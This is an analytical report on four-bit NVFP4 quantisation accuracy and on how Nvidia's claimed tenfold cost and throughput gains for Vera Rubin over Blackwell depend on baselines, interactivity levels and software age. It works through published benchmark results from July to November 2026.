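Most developers train in higher precision and convert the finished model to lower precision, a process called post-training quantisation. The loss of accuracy varies greatly. The table gives scores in per cent on AIME25, a set of competition maths problems, and AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents. The last column shows models that were trained further to recover lost accuracy.

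| Model | Test | BF16 | Converted to NVFP4 | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | AIME25 | 79.6 | 62.9 | 68.5 |
| AceReason Nemotron 7B | AIME25 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | AIME25 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 87.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | AA-LCR | 35.9 | 31.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | AIME25 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 45.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | AA-LCR | 58.3 | 58.1 | none needed |

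The Qwen figures come from *Beyond Output Matching* (2026). Most of the model's losses on a coding test were on medium and hard problems. It still solved nearly all the easy ones, so an easy benchmark would have shown little of the loss. The next four rows come from *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026), a report by Nvidia researchers, and the last comes from *Nemotron 3 Super*.

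Model size explains some of the variation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that NVFP4 lowered scores on average by 0.6 points for the 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter one. FP8 caused almost no loss for either.

Accuracy also depends on which layers are converted to four bits. The 49-billion-parameter model in the table lost almost 14 points with all its matrix-multiplication layers in four bits. For Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia used software that measured each layer's sensitivity and chose its format accordingly. The routed experts, which hold most of the parameters, went to NVFP4, while attention stayed in 8 or 16 bits. The converted model kept a median of 99.8% of its BF16 score across the benchmarks. Its largest drop was from 55.2 to 52.8 on a test of following instructions over several turns. Similarly, Beam, a model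 for long agent sessions, uses four bits only for its experts, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Nemotron 3 Super may also have benefited from having already been trained in NVFP4. *LongLive-2.0* (2026) reports that its video generator produced blurred eyes when converted to NVFP4 after training but stayed close to BF16 quality when trained in NVFP4.

There is less evidence on long contexts. At a million tokens, Nemotron 3 Super scored 91.6 in both formats on RULER, a synthetic test that mostly involves finding information in long text. That result may not generalise, since Nemotron 3 Nano fell 4.6 points on AA-LCR. The K2-Horizon developers also caution that their short tests don't establish accuracy at full context length.

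### Repairing the damage

Developers can try to recover accuracy lost to four-bit rounding through quantisation-aware training, which means continuing to train the model with the rounding switched on. This can make a model worse if it gained its skills through reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward. Xin and colleagues found that it cut AceReason's AIME25 score from 58.7 to 46.1. The model learned to imitate older examples in the extra training data, which overwrote some of what it had learned by trial.

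Their alternative is distillation. The original model acts as a teacher, and the four-bit copy learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. This produced the repaired scores in the table using between 0.3 and 6 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used in pretraining, but Qwen3-4B recovered only about a third of what it had lost. Improved forms of quantisation-aware training have also helped on ordinary models. In *QUASAR* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 68.6 in BF16, 67.1 after standard quantisation-aware training and 67.6 after the new method.

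Lower precision can also make a model's answers longer, and so more expensive, without reducing its accuracy scores. While preparing Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia stored one part of the model's running memory in 16 bits instead of 32. Accuracy on a coding test held steady, but the answers grew by 37% to 40% until Nvidia changed the rounding method. The error didn't come from four-bit arithmetic, but it makes sense to check answer length with NVFP4 too, because cheaper tokens save less if the model needs more of them.

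### Does four-bit inference sacrifice quality?

In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Koparkar (2026) wrote on Nvidia's blog that NVFP4, the company's four-bit format, compresses model weights and raises throughput "without sacrificing output quality". SemiAnalysis disagreed in November. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) compared Nvidia's GPUs with Google's TPU chips on GLM-5.2, an open model, and wrote that NVFP4 still beat the TPU's FP8 results, "but with accuracy / quality loss".

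The disagreement narrows when weights and activations are considered separately. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) found that converting only the weights to NVFP4 lowered scores by an average of 0.43 points across six benchmarks, although the model's top-ranked token changed 8% to 13% of the time. *K2-Horizon* reports a direct test of the two parts on its largest model. The average over three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points when both weights and activations were four-bit, but the loss disappeared when the activations used 8 or 16 bits instead.

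Koparkar's statement is about weights, and for them it is close to true. Four-bit weights alone save memory, and they speed up decode when memory bandwidth is the limit. But the chip can use its four-bit arithmetic only if the activations are also in four bits, and four-bit activations caused K2-Horizon's loss. SemiAnalysis is right that full NVFP4 usually loses some quality compared with FP8. For large models whose four-bit layers are carefully chosen, the published losses average about a point or less.

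Comparing Rubin in NVFP4 with older hardware in FP8 exaggerates Rubin's speed advantage and also means comparing models of different accuracy. If both machines run the same NVFP4 model, the accuracy loss is the same for both and doesn't distort the speed ratio.

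## What the tenfold lower token cost assumes

Nvidia's claim that Vera Rubin cuts the cost of a token to a tenth comes with very little small print. On its product page, Nvidia bases the figure on the model Kimi-K2-Thinking, with 32,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output, and compares the GB200 NVL72 with the Vera Rubin NVL72. The text beside the chart adds that the saving is for "highly interactive, deep reasoning agentic AI". To reproduce the figure, a buyer would also need to know:

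- the interactivity, in tokens per second per user, at which Nvidia compared the racks
- the hourly cost of each rack, and whether that is a rental price or the cost of ownership
- the software on each rack, and how old it was
- the number format on each side
- how much of the time the racks were busy
- whether the million tokens include input, and whether the GPUs that handle prefill count towards the cost.

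Nvidia has made more specific claims about other products, which readers can check. For the GB300, it advertises $0.123 per million tokens at 116 tokens per second per user, names the serving software, and credits the figure to SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark, as of April 2026.

The January blog gives few of the missing details. Aubrey's cost chart and his chart of throughput against interactivity both show the tenfold gain only at "interactive" points. He didn't label either result a projection, and neither does the product page. But the first measurements from live hardware weren't published until July, so the January figure probably came from a simulation.

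Tom's Hardware reported Nvidia as saying in January that the saving held "across a broad range of models". The footnote supports it for one.

### From throughput to cost

Written out for a single GPU, the definition of token cost given earlier becomes:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per GPU ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600) × 1,000,000

Published results for a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.5 and closely related models illustrate the formula. The throughput figures come from SemiAnalysis, and its *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives the hourly cost of $1.86 per GPU.

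| Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million by the formula | Cost SemiAnalysis lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,980 | $0.058 | $0.06 |
| 103 | 1,545 | $0.334 | $0.33 |
| 141 | 733 | $0.705 | $0.70 |

These tests used prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, so the dollar amounts don't carry over to Nvidia's workload. But making output 2.2 times as fast for each user made each token 12 times as expensive, which shows how steep the trade-off between interactivity and throughput can be.

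To compare two systems, divide one cost by the other. The 3,600 and the million cancel, which leaves:

cost gain = throughput ratio ÷ hourly price ratio

In a July 2026 analysis for SemiAnalysis, Ibarra and colleagues estimated that a Rubin GPU costs 1.9 times as much per hour to own as a GB200 GPU. At that ratio, a tenfold cut in cost per token requires 19 times the throughput per GPU.

The formula assumes that both systems are busy all the time. An idle rack costs nearly as much as a working one, so if the old rack is busy 80% of the time and the new one 40%, a tenfold saving shrinks to fivefold. Smaller operators risk this because a rack with twenty times the throughput needs twenty times the demand to stay as busy.

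How tokens are counted matters less, as long as the method is the same for both racks. A request in Nvidia's workload involves 40,000 tokens, of which only 8,000 are output, so including input makes the cost per million tokens look five times lower but doesn't change the ratio between the racks. Leaving out some of the GPUs can change that ratio. Many services run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and SemiAnalysis warns that its cost figures for such systems cover only the prefill GPUs or only the decode GPUs. This complicates any comparison with a system that runs both on the same GPUs.

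### Tenfold per megawatt or tenfold per GPU

According to DataCenterNews, Nvidia said that the tenfold gain it also claims in throughput per megawatt would cut the cost per million tokens to one-tenth. That follows only if a megawatt of Rubin costs the same per hour as a megawatt of GB200. The cost gain equals the per-megawatt gain multiplied by the ratio of Rubin's power to GB200's and divided by the ratio of Rubin's hourly price to GB200's.

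Nvidia said at its January keynote that Vera Rubin uses twice as much power as Grace Blackwell, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA CES 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026). Ten times the throughput per megawatt would then mean twenty times the throughput per GPU. If the price per GPU also doubles, the cost per token falls tenfold, so Nvidia's throughput and cost claims are consistent.

However, costs usually rise somewhat faster than power. In the SemiAnalysis comparison, a tenfold gain per megawatt reduced costs only about eightfold. Nvidia reported that GB300 had 50 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, but 35 times lower cost.

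It is also unclear whether the January chart shows throughput per megawatt or per GPU. Nvidia's caption describes a tenfold gain in throughput per megawatt, but the chart description in Aubrey's article gives the vertical axis as tokens per second per GPU. Because power per GPU doubles, a tenfold gain per GPU would be only fivefold per megawatt. At twice the hourly price, the cost per token would then fall by a factor of five.

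### Why faster parts don't add up to ten

Rubin has 2.4 times GB200's memory bandwidth and, by Nvidia's count, which mixes sparse and dense speeds, five times its compute. These gains speed up different parts of the job, and the times for those parts add together, so the gains can't be multiplied to get a twelvefold speedup. If both machines handle the same number of users in the same way, the whole job can't speed up by more than its most improved part.

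For the 32-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, prefill for a 32,000-token prompt takes at least 0.20 seconds on one GB200 GPU and 0.06 seconds on Rubin, a 3.5-fold speedup.

In decode, writing 8,000 tokens means reading the weights 8,000 times, which takes 16 seconds on GB200 and 6.7 on Rubin. If 80 users share each read, every user's share is 0.20 seconds on GB200 and 0.08 on Rubin. Adding prefill gives about 0.40 seconds of GPU time per request against 0.14, so Rubin is 2.9 times as fast. Using Nvidia's sparse figure of 50 petaflops for prefill raises that to 3.3. (This leaves out the key-value cache.)

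Kimi K2 needs far larger batches before arithmetic becomes the limit. It has 384 experts and uses eight for each token, according to Creative Strategies' *NVIDIA CES 2026*, so each expert handles one token in 48 on average. A GB200 system has to process about 15,000 tokens at once for each expert to receive the 310 calculated earlier. Rubin needs about 22,000. An interactive service will usually process far fewer at once, so memory speed matters more than petaflops for most of its decoding.

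Spreading the experts over 72 GPUs helps because each GPU has to store and read only about five experts per layer, compared with 48 if they were spread over eight GPUs. But GB200 also links 72 GPUs, so Rubin gains here only from its faster links, which have 1.7 times the bandwidth.

The delay before data arrives can matter as much as bandwidth. If a model has 60 layers and its GPUs exchange data twice in each, a delay of 10 microseconds per exchange means each token takes at least 1.2 milliseconds, however few users there are. Rubin's "counted writes" feature lets the receiving GPU track arriving data directly, without a separate round of signalling. ServeTheHome reports that this lowers NVLink delays and helps throughput at high interactivity. Nvidia also describes starting one operation before the previous one has finished, which removes idle gaps. Neither source quantifies the combined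 effect, so these changes could contribute more to the tenfold claim than the specification sheet suggests.

Attention is the only place where a component improves more than fivefold. By Aubrey's figures, each processing block on Rubin computes four times as many 16-bit exponentials per clock cycle as a GB200 block. With more blocks and a faster clock, the whole chip computes seven times as many per second. If it also discards half the attention scores, the softmax step could in principle run 14 times as fast. But softmax is only part of the work. If it took a fifth of GB200's time and ran seven times as fast on Rubin, while everything else ran 3.5 times as fast, the whole workload would run 3.9 times as fast.

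### How the gap widens at high speed

All of those calculations assume that both machines serve the same number of users at once. Nvidia's comparison instead holds interactivity constant, so a faster machine can fit more users into each batch.

Some of the extra users fit because Rubin has more memory. A trillion parameters in NVFP4 take up about 560 gigabytes. That leaves roughly 180 gigabytes for users' key-value caches on four GB200 GPUs and 590 on four Rubin GPUs, over three times as much. If the model is spread over the whole rack, the weights take up a much smaller share of memory, and Rubin has only 1.6 times as much free memory.

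At high interactivity, the operator usually runs out of time before memory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old system spends 5 milliseconds per token on work that doesn't depend on the number of users, such as reading weights and waiting for the links, and can serve 36 users with each further millisecond. A new system that does all of this exactly 2.4 times as fast spends 2.08 milliseconds on the fixed work and can serve 86.4 users with each further millisecond.

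At 60 tokens per second per user, each token has to be ready within 16.7 milliseconds. After its fixed work, the old system has 11.7 milliseconds left, enough to serve 420 users, and the new one has 14.6, enough for 1,260. At 180 tokens per second per user, the limit falls to 5.56 milliseconds. The old system then has 0.56 milliseconds left and serves 20 users, while the new one has 3.47 and serves 300.

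The costs in this table, also invented, assume that the old system costs $100 an hour and the new one $200.

| Tokens per second per user | Users served, old / new | Total tokens per second, old / new | Throughput ratio | Cost per million tokens, old / new | Cost gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 420 / 1,260 | 25,200 / 75,600 | 3x | $1.10 / $0.73 | 1.5x |
| 144 | 70 / 420 | 10,080 / 60,480 | 6x | $2.76 / $0.92 | 3x |
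| 180 | 20 / 300 | 3,600 / 54,000 | 15x | $7.72 / $1.03 | 7.5x |

The hardware is the same in every row. The ratio grows because the required speed is approaching the old system's limit, here 200 tokens per second. If *x* is the required speed as a share of that limit, the throughput ratio is (2.4 − *x*) ÷ (1 − *x*). The ratio is close to 2.4 at very low speeds and reaches ten at 169 tokens per second. At 185 it reaches twenty, which is what a tenfold cost saving requires if the price doubles. At 190 it is 29. At 200 the old system can't serve anyone, so there is no ratio. Whoever picks the operating point can therefore get almost any multiple above 2.4 and still describe the same two machines accurately.

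The fast service on the new system also costs slightly less per token than the slow service did on the old one, so an operator could triple the speed and keep its prices the same. If the speed stays at 60, the operator's costs fall by only a third.

Real systems behave similarly. SemiAnalysis compared GB200 with the Hopper-generation H100 on the model DeepSeek R1 at three operating points, and GB200 was about 7, 16 and 20 times cheaper per token. From the first point to the third, GB200's cost per million tokens rose only from $0.08 to $0.11, while the H100's rose from $0.59 to $2.18 as the number of requests it handled at once fell from about 95 to 16.

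The invented example oversimplifies by having the ratio rise until the old system stops. Operators can rearrange a real model as they approach the limit, for instance by splitting each layer across more GPUs, so throughput may level off at a low value before it reaches zero. This may be why the gap in CoreWeave's July test was widest in the middle of the range. Newer racks also aren't always cheaper at high speed. In another DeepSeek R1 comparison, SemiAnalysis found GB300 2.5 times cheaper at the slowest point than the B200, a Blackwell GPU usually sold in eight-GPU servers. At the fastest point, GB300 was handling only about 20 requests and cost 1.8 times as much as the B200, though the warning about which GPUs count applies here.

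### How the baseline changes the ratio

Near the old system's limit, anything that moves the limit has a large effect on the ratio. If better software cuts the old system's fixed work in the example from 5 milliseconds to 4, the system can serve 56 users instead of 20 at 180 tokens per second, and the throughput ratio drops from 15 to 5.4. At 60 tokens per second, the same change lowers the ratio only from 3 to 2.8.

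The missing software dates are a serious omission. When SemiAnalysis replaced GB200 results from 2025 with results from July 2026, Rubin's largest cost advantage fell from about eight times to three. Nvidia can fairly respond that Rubin's software is new and will also improve, but a buyer choosing between the two racks today needs to know how both perform now.

Using GB200 rather than GB300 as the baseline also matters more at high speed than the specifications suggest. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares systems at 200 tokens per second per user on a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with short prompts. A million tokens cost $5.92 on GB200 and $2.10 on GB300. At that speed, a customer could cut its costs by nearly two-thirds by moving from GB200 to GB300, without buying Rubin.

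Nvidia hasn't disclosed where on the curve its tenfold figure lies. In CoreWeave's test, the tenfold gain per megawatt came at about 150 tokens per second per user. Aubrey called 50 a conventional rate, and SemiAnalysis described 150 as roughly 50% faster than the "fast mode" then available on frontier models. If Nvidia's January figure comes from a similar point, it applies to a premium service that few customers were buying when Nvidia made the claim.

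### Which workloads resemble the footnote

The closest match to these assumptions is a reasoning model with around a trillion parameters, most of them in experts, serving people or coding agents that have to wait for long answers. But agents often work with far more than 32,000 input tokens. ServeTheHome reports a range of 100,000 to 400,000, citing Nvidia's Hot Chips talk.

Longer inputs could raise or lower the ratio. Each user's key-value cache takes longer to read, which lowers the top speed of the older rack. In the SemiAnalysis data, GB300 can generate 200 tokens per second per user on DeepSeek V4 Pro with short prompts but can't reach that speed on AgentX, the benchmark built from recorded coding sessions. Rubin's advantage there might be much more than tenfold, or the ratio might be meaningless. But an agent resends mostly the same text at each step, so services can keep the earlier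 cache and skip most of the prefill, as Koparkar describes. A saving in prefill then matters less. Nvidia's footnote doesn't specify whether any of the 32,000 tokens were already cached.

Ordinary chat doesn't fit these assumptions well. Koparkar puts typical inputs and outputs at 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and people read only about five tokens a second, so a chatbot that answers without long private reasoning gains little from running at 150 tokens a second. Operators can run it in large batches on either rack, well away from the limit.

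Overnight jobs differ even more from the case Nvidia used. With very large batches, the throughput gain over GB200 should be between the memory ratio of 2.4 and the dense compute ratio of 3.5. At twice the hourly price, that makes tokens 1.2 to 1.75 times cheaper. The July results from SemiAnalysis fit this range, with Rubin about 1.5 times cheaper than GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user.

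Small and dense models also gain less, even at fairly high speeds. The 32-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, so faster links between GPUs don't help. Reading its weights takes 2 milliseconds on GB200, which limits it to about 500 tokens per second. At 150 tokens per second, it runs at 30% of that limit, and the formula gives a throughput ratio of only 3.

Most companies run a mix of slow and fast services, and the slow traffic can account for most of the cost. Suppose 90% of a company's tokens come from the 60-token service in the invented example and 10% from the 180-token service. Its average cost per million tokens would fall from $1.76 to $0.76, a 2.3-fold reduction, even though the fast service alone would become 7.5 times cheaper. Before budgeting for a particular gain, an operator can test how close its current racks are to their limit by raising the speed per user by 10% or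 20%. If throughput drops sharply, a gain near Nvidia's figure is plausible for that service.

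## Measured inference results, July to November 2026

In published tests, Vera Rubin's inference performance ranged from 3.7 to 30 times Blackwell's. Nvidia or companies working with it ran nearly all of these tests, and the largest gain came at a speed that was probably close to the Blackwell rack's limit. At ordinary speeds, Vera Rubin had about twice the throughput per megawatt of GB300 in the best comparison that used up-to-date GB300 software.

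### The tenfold result from July

CoreWeave tested DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, using 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At about 150 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced ten times as many output tokens per megawatt as GB200. CoreWeave lists 80,000 tokens per second per megawatt for GB200 at that speed, and Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift*, gives 800,000 for Rubin. (The full headline puts both racks at "150MW", apparently a misreading of 150 tokens per second.)

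CoreWeave ran both racks in NVFP4 with the same main optimisations. It spread the experts over many GPUs, gave prefill and decode separate GPUs, and used multi-token prediction, in which the system drafts several tokens at once and then checks them. The number format therefore doesn't inflate the ratio, but the age of the software does. Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that the GB200 results dated from 2025. They compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with their own July 2026 runs on Blackwell, counting power in the same way:

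| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's gain per megawatt over GB200, 2025 software | Rubin's gain per megawatt over GB300, July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | under 3x at the slowest speeds | about 2x |
| 150 | 10x | between 2x and 4x |
| 200 | 6x | about 4x |
| 300 | GB200 can't run this fast | 5.4x |

The 5.4 is a poor guide because GB300 can barely run the model at 300 tokens per second. (The article's opening summary describes 5.4 as the gain over GB200, but its detailed results attribute it to GB300.)

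Rubin's throughput also falls as the speed for each user rises. It delivers 800,000 tokens per second per megawatt at 150 tokens per second per user, but about 96,000 at 300 and 71,000 at 350. Neither Blackwell rack can run the model at 350, so Rubin would let an operator offer a speed it couldn't before, at a much higher cost per token than at 150.

Gains per GPU are larger than gains per megawatt because a Rubin GPU uses more power than a Blackwell GPU. Based on SemiAnalysis' cost and power ratios, it uses about 1.4 times as much power as a GB300 GPU and 1.6 times as much as a GB200 GPU, including a share of cooling and other equipment. Twice GB300's throughput per megawatt is therefore about 2.8 times its throughput per GPU. That is slightly more than the specifications suggest, since Rubin has 2.3 times GB300's dense four-bit speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth.

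The July test may also understate Rubin's performance. The rack was a pre-production sample from Dell that was not networked to other racks, and the model tested, DeepSeek R1, is small by 2026 standards. Ibarra and colleagues expected Rubin to do better on models with several trillion parameters and on long agent sessions, where memory matters more.

### AgentX and the thirtyfold result

Nvidia published results for long agent sessions in August, reporting up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt. It used AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. A coding agent calls the model again after each file it reads or command it runs, so its prompt keeps growing. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains how a run works:

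1. The benchmark keeps a fixed number of sessions active. Each session is a main conversation plus any sub-agents it starts.
2. Each turn sends the whole history so far. The text is synthetic, but its length and its overlap with earlier turns match the recording.
3. Between turns, the benchmark waits as long as the original agent did, except that it shortens periods when every session is idle.
4. The model has to write as many tokens as in the recording, so it can't save time with a shorter answer.
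5. The run lasts at least 15 minutes. The tester then repeats it with more sessions to trace how throughput changes with speed per user.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that a system can reuse its key-value cache for more than 95% of each prompt, so results depend heavily on how well the system manages that cache. Each conversation starts with a unique marker, so a system can't gain speed by reusing one session's cache for another.

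AgentX reports speed per user in two ways. Standard interactivity is measured from the first token, while end-to-end interactivity includes the wait before it. If a 500-token answer begins after 3 seconds and then takes 5 seconds to generate, its standard speed is 100 tokens per second and its end-to-end speed is about 63. A comparison between systems is only fair if it uses the same measure for both.

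For the thirtyfold result, Nvidia ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, at 160 tokens per second per user. The contexts exceeded 140,000 tokens, according to ServeTheHome. Since AgentX replaces tool calls with pauses, the result leaves out any benefit from the Vera CPUs. Koparkar also advertised up to 35 times lower cost per token, which also depends on hardware prices.

The choice of speed probably explains most of the thirtyfold gain. A gap that wide suggests that GB300 was close to its limit at 160 tokens per second. Thirty times the throughput per megawatt is about 42 times per GPU. In the simplified model from the previous section, a rack that is 2.4 times as fast shows a 42-fold gain when the older rack is at 97% of its top speed, which would put GB300's top speed at about 165 tokens per second. If both racks ran at 100 tokens per second instead, the same model would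 give a gain of 4.5 times per GPU, or about 3 times per megawatt. Real racks don't follow the model exactly, but the thirtyfold figure is a poor guide to the gain for slower services.

SemiAnalysis had not reviewed Nvidia's measurements when Nvidia published them. In July, Nvidia had promised to submit verifiable Rubin results by the end of September to InferenceX, the SemiAnalysis benchmark suite that includes AgentX. On 5 November, Shan and colleagues listed Rubin among the hardware that InferenceX covers, and *About InferenceX* also lists it.

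SemiAnalysis therefore has Rubin runs of its own, but they don't confirm the figure of 30. Confirming it would take published runs of both racks on the same model at 160 tokens per second. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) again claimed a lead on AgentX but gave no ratio. SemiAnalysis' detailed article on Rubin's inference performance dates from July and relies on CoreWeave's measurements. Buyers can check newer results on the InferenceX dashboard, where each point links to a log with the software version and settings.

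### Smaller gains in September and October

MLPerf Inference is MLCommons' benchmark suite for running trained models. Schilling reported in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that the September round, v6.1, was the first to include Rubin. vLLM (2026), an open-source project that develops model-serving software, reports that Rubin's best result was 3.7 times GB300's throughput on a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

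The smallest headline gain, 3.7, is slightly larger than the largest improvement over GB300 in the earlier specification table, which is 3.5 for dense FP8 arithmetic. Software probably accounts for part of the difference. vLLM tuned several operations for Rubin and arranged the expert weights so that each part of the chip reads from the nearest memory.

On 9 October vLLM announced that Vera Rubin had reached 7.8 times GB200's throughput per GPU on AgentX "at matched interactivity". Nvidia, Red Hat and Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, helped write the announcement. Its list of highlights doesn't give the model or the interactivity level.

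If a Rubin GPU uses 1.6 to 2 times the power of a GB200 GPU, vLLM's 7.8-times gain per GPU over GB200 is about 4 to 5 times per megawatt. The gain would also be smaller against GB300. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* compares the two at three speeds. GB300's throughput per GPU is 1.3 times GB200's at one speed, 1.9 times at another and slightly lower than GB200's at the third. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the SemiAnalysis article list puts GB300's largest advantage at 2.83 times. If GB300's advantage is between 1.3 and 2.83 times, vLLM's result would be roughly 3 to 6 times GB300 per GPU.

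### MLPerf Endpoints on Kimi K3

MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons introduced in November, tests a complete service through the kind of interface customers use. Its workload consists of coding sessions and business workflows. The median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to 200,000 by the 300th, according to Nvidia (2026). The benchmark compares the model's tool calls with reference answers, and a separate set of coding problems checks that faster serving hasn't made the model worse.

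Nvidia's main comparison uses Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Both systems had to deliver at least 50 tokens per second per user, including the wait for the first token. The last four rows are calculated from Nvidia's figures.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Rubin ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Requests served at once | 1,024 | 48 | 21 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 | 18.7 |
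| Average tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 | 0.9 |
| Wait for first token (90th percentile) | 4.7 s | 2.3 s | 2 |
| Power | 100.89 kW | 60 kW | 1.7 |
| Requests per GPU | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 36.8 | 11.1 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 | 28 |
| Power per GPU | 3.15 kW | 1.25 kW | 2.5 |

Nvidia advertises the gain per kilowatt as "over 10x". The gain per GPU is much larger because Nvidia allotted each Rubin GPU 2.5 times as much power as each GB300 GPU. SemiAnalysis' figures imply a ratio of only 1.4. Nvidia's allotment of 1,250 watts per GB300 GPU is also below the 1,400-watt limit that SemiAnalysis gives for the GPU alone, without CPUs and networking. With SemiAnalysis' power ratio, Rubin's lead per kilowatt would be about 20x, so Nvidia's power figures probably don't exaggerate Rubin's gain per kilowatt.

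Rubin only just met the response-speed threshold of 50 while GB300 exceeded it by 12%, although Koparkar describes the comparison as "at the same response speed". GB300 could perhaps have served more requests before slowing to the threshold. The slowest tenth of Rubin's requests waited at least 4.7 seconds for the first token, twice the equivalent figure for GB300.

MLCommons had verified the GB300 result by 16 November, but Rubin's was still provisional. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that MLCommons published Rubin results on 23 November, but doesn't say whether the run in Nvidia's comparison had passed review. Any budget based on the 41,414 figure should therefore allow for it to change.

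Nexithon cites results for two other loads. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, Rubin produced 48,929 tokens per second, and the 90th-percentile wait for the first token was 9.2 seconds. With five, it produced 804 tokens per second, and the wait was 0.2 seconds. Nexithon doesn't name the model, but the result for the larger load looks like the next point on the Kimi K3 curve. If so, 50% more requests than the previous point raised throughput by only 18% and nearly doubled the wait.

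### How well tuned was GB300?

GB300 handled one request per GPU, which is surprisingly few for a service running at 50 tokens per second. Memory size doesn't explain the low number. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,490 gigabytes at four bits. The 48 GB300 GPUs have about 13,800 gigabytes of memory in total and the 32 Rubin GPUs have 9,200, so GB300 had more room for users' caches.

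GB300's limit also appears to be well above 50 tokens per second. In its August post on AgentX, Nvidia reported that GB300 could run Kimi K3 at up to about 215 tokens per second per user. If that limit applied here, the simplified model would predict a gain of about 3 times per GPU, not 28. The limit may well be lower on MLPerf Endpoints, which counts the wait for the first token. A 200-token reply that starts after two seconds can't average more than 100 tokens per second. But the wait also counts in Rubin's results, and Rubin's waits were longer.

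Nvidia's summary of the Endpoints results also compares the systems with the same number of requests. Across Kimi K3 and two smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each user's speed was 3 to 5 times as high on Rubin as on Blackwell. At matched speed, Rubin's throughput per kilowatt was 5 to 10 times as high. A fivefold increase in speed per user is hard to explain by components that improved by at most 3.5 times. Shorter delays between GPUs may have helped, and better software for Rubin is another likely cause.

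Other evidence suggests that GB300's software for new models was still immature. SemiAnalysis hadn't yet added Kimi K3 to its benchmark in late July, and it later found that AMD's MI355X, which isn't a 72-GPU rack system, beat GB300 on part of the performance-per-dollar curve for that model. Shan and colleagues reported in November that Nvidia had engineers and AI agents working nights and weekends to improve GB300's results on Qwen3.5 after Google's TPU had beaten it. Shan and colleagues thought GB300 could still regain a slight lead in four-bit arithmetic.

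Performance also depends on the serving system around the GPUs. In a test that Nexithon describes, Nebius and the storage company WEKA ran 512 coding sessions on one eight-GPU B300 server. When the server kept old caches only in GPU memory, it had to repeat 60% of its prefill work. Adding shared flash storage for the caches increased output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold and raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. The increase in output required no new GPUs and was as large as Rubin's best gain over GB300 in MLPerf Inference.

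Running one request per GPU suggests a setup far from the best the GB300 rack can do, even though Nvidia has good reason to make its own product perform well. The elevenfold figure is accurate for the two results but probably too high as an estimate of what Rubin's hardware adds. A newer GB300 submission at 50 tokens per second would give a much better estimate.

### Why the results range from 3.7 to 30

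The tests use different baselines, units and speeds, so they can all be correct.

| Month in 2026 and source | Workload | Baseline | Tokens per second per user | Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, CoreWeave | DeepSeek R1, short prompts | GB200, 2025 software | 150 | 10x per megawatt |
| July, CoreWeave's Rubin data against SemiAnalysis' GB300 data | DeepSeek R1, short prompts | GB300, July 2026 software | up to 100 | about 2x per megawatt |
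| August, Nvidia | AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300 | 160 | up to 30x per megawatt |
| September, MLPerf Inference result reported by vLLM | Vision-language model | GB300 | not given | up to 3.7x throughput |
| October, vLLM with Nvidia | AgentX | GB200 | matched, value not given | 7.8x per GPU |
| November, Nvidia (Rubin result provisional) | MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | GB300 | at least 50 | 11x per kilowatt, 28x per GPU |

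The gap between the two AgentX results widens when both are expressed as per-GPU gains over GB300. Nvidia's 30 times GB300 per megawatt becomes about 42 times, and vLLM's 7.8 times GB200 becomes roughly 3 to 6 times. The simplified model gave 4.5 times GB300 at 100 tokens per second, which is within vLLM's range. A difference in speed could therefore account for the whole gap, though the software and possibly the AI model also differed.

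CoreWeave's tenfold figure also owes part of its size to the old software on its baseline.

The SemiAnalysis figure, a gain of about 2 times per megawatt, is the best starting point for an operator with GB300 racks, short prompts and speeds up to 100 tokens per second. The evidence is much less settled for long agent sessions on models with trillions of parameters, where the gain per megawatt could be around 3 times or above 10 times, depending mainly on the speed and on how well the operator's GB300 software already works.

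### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

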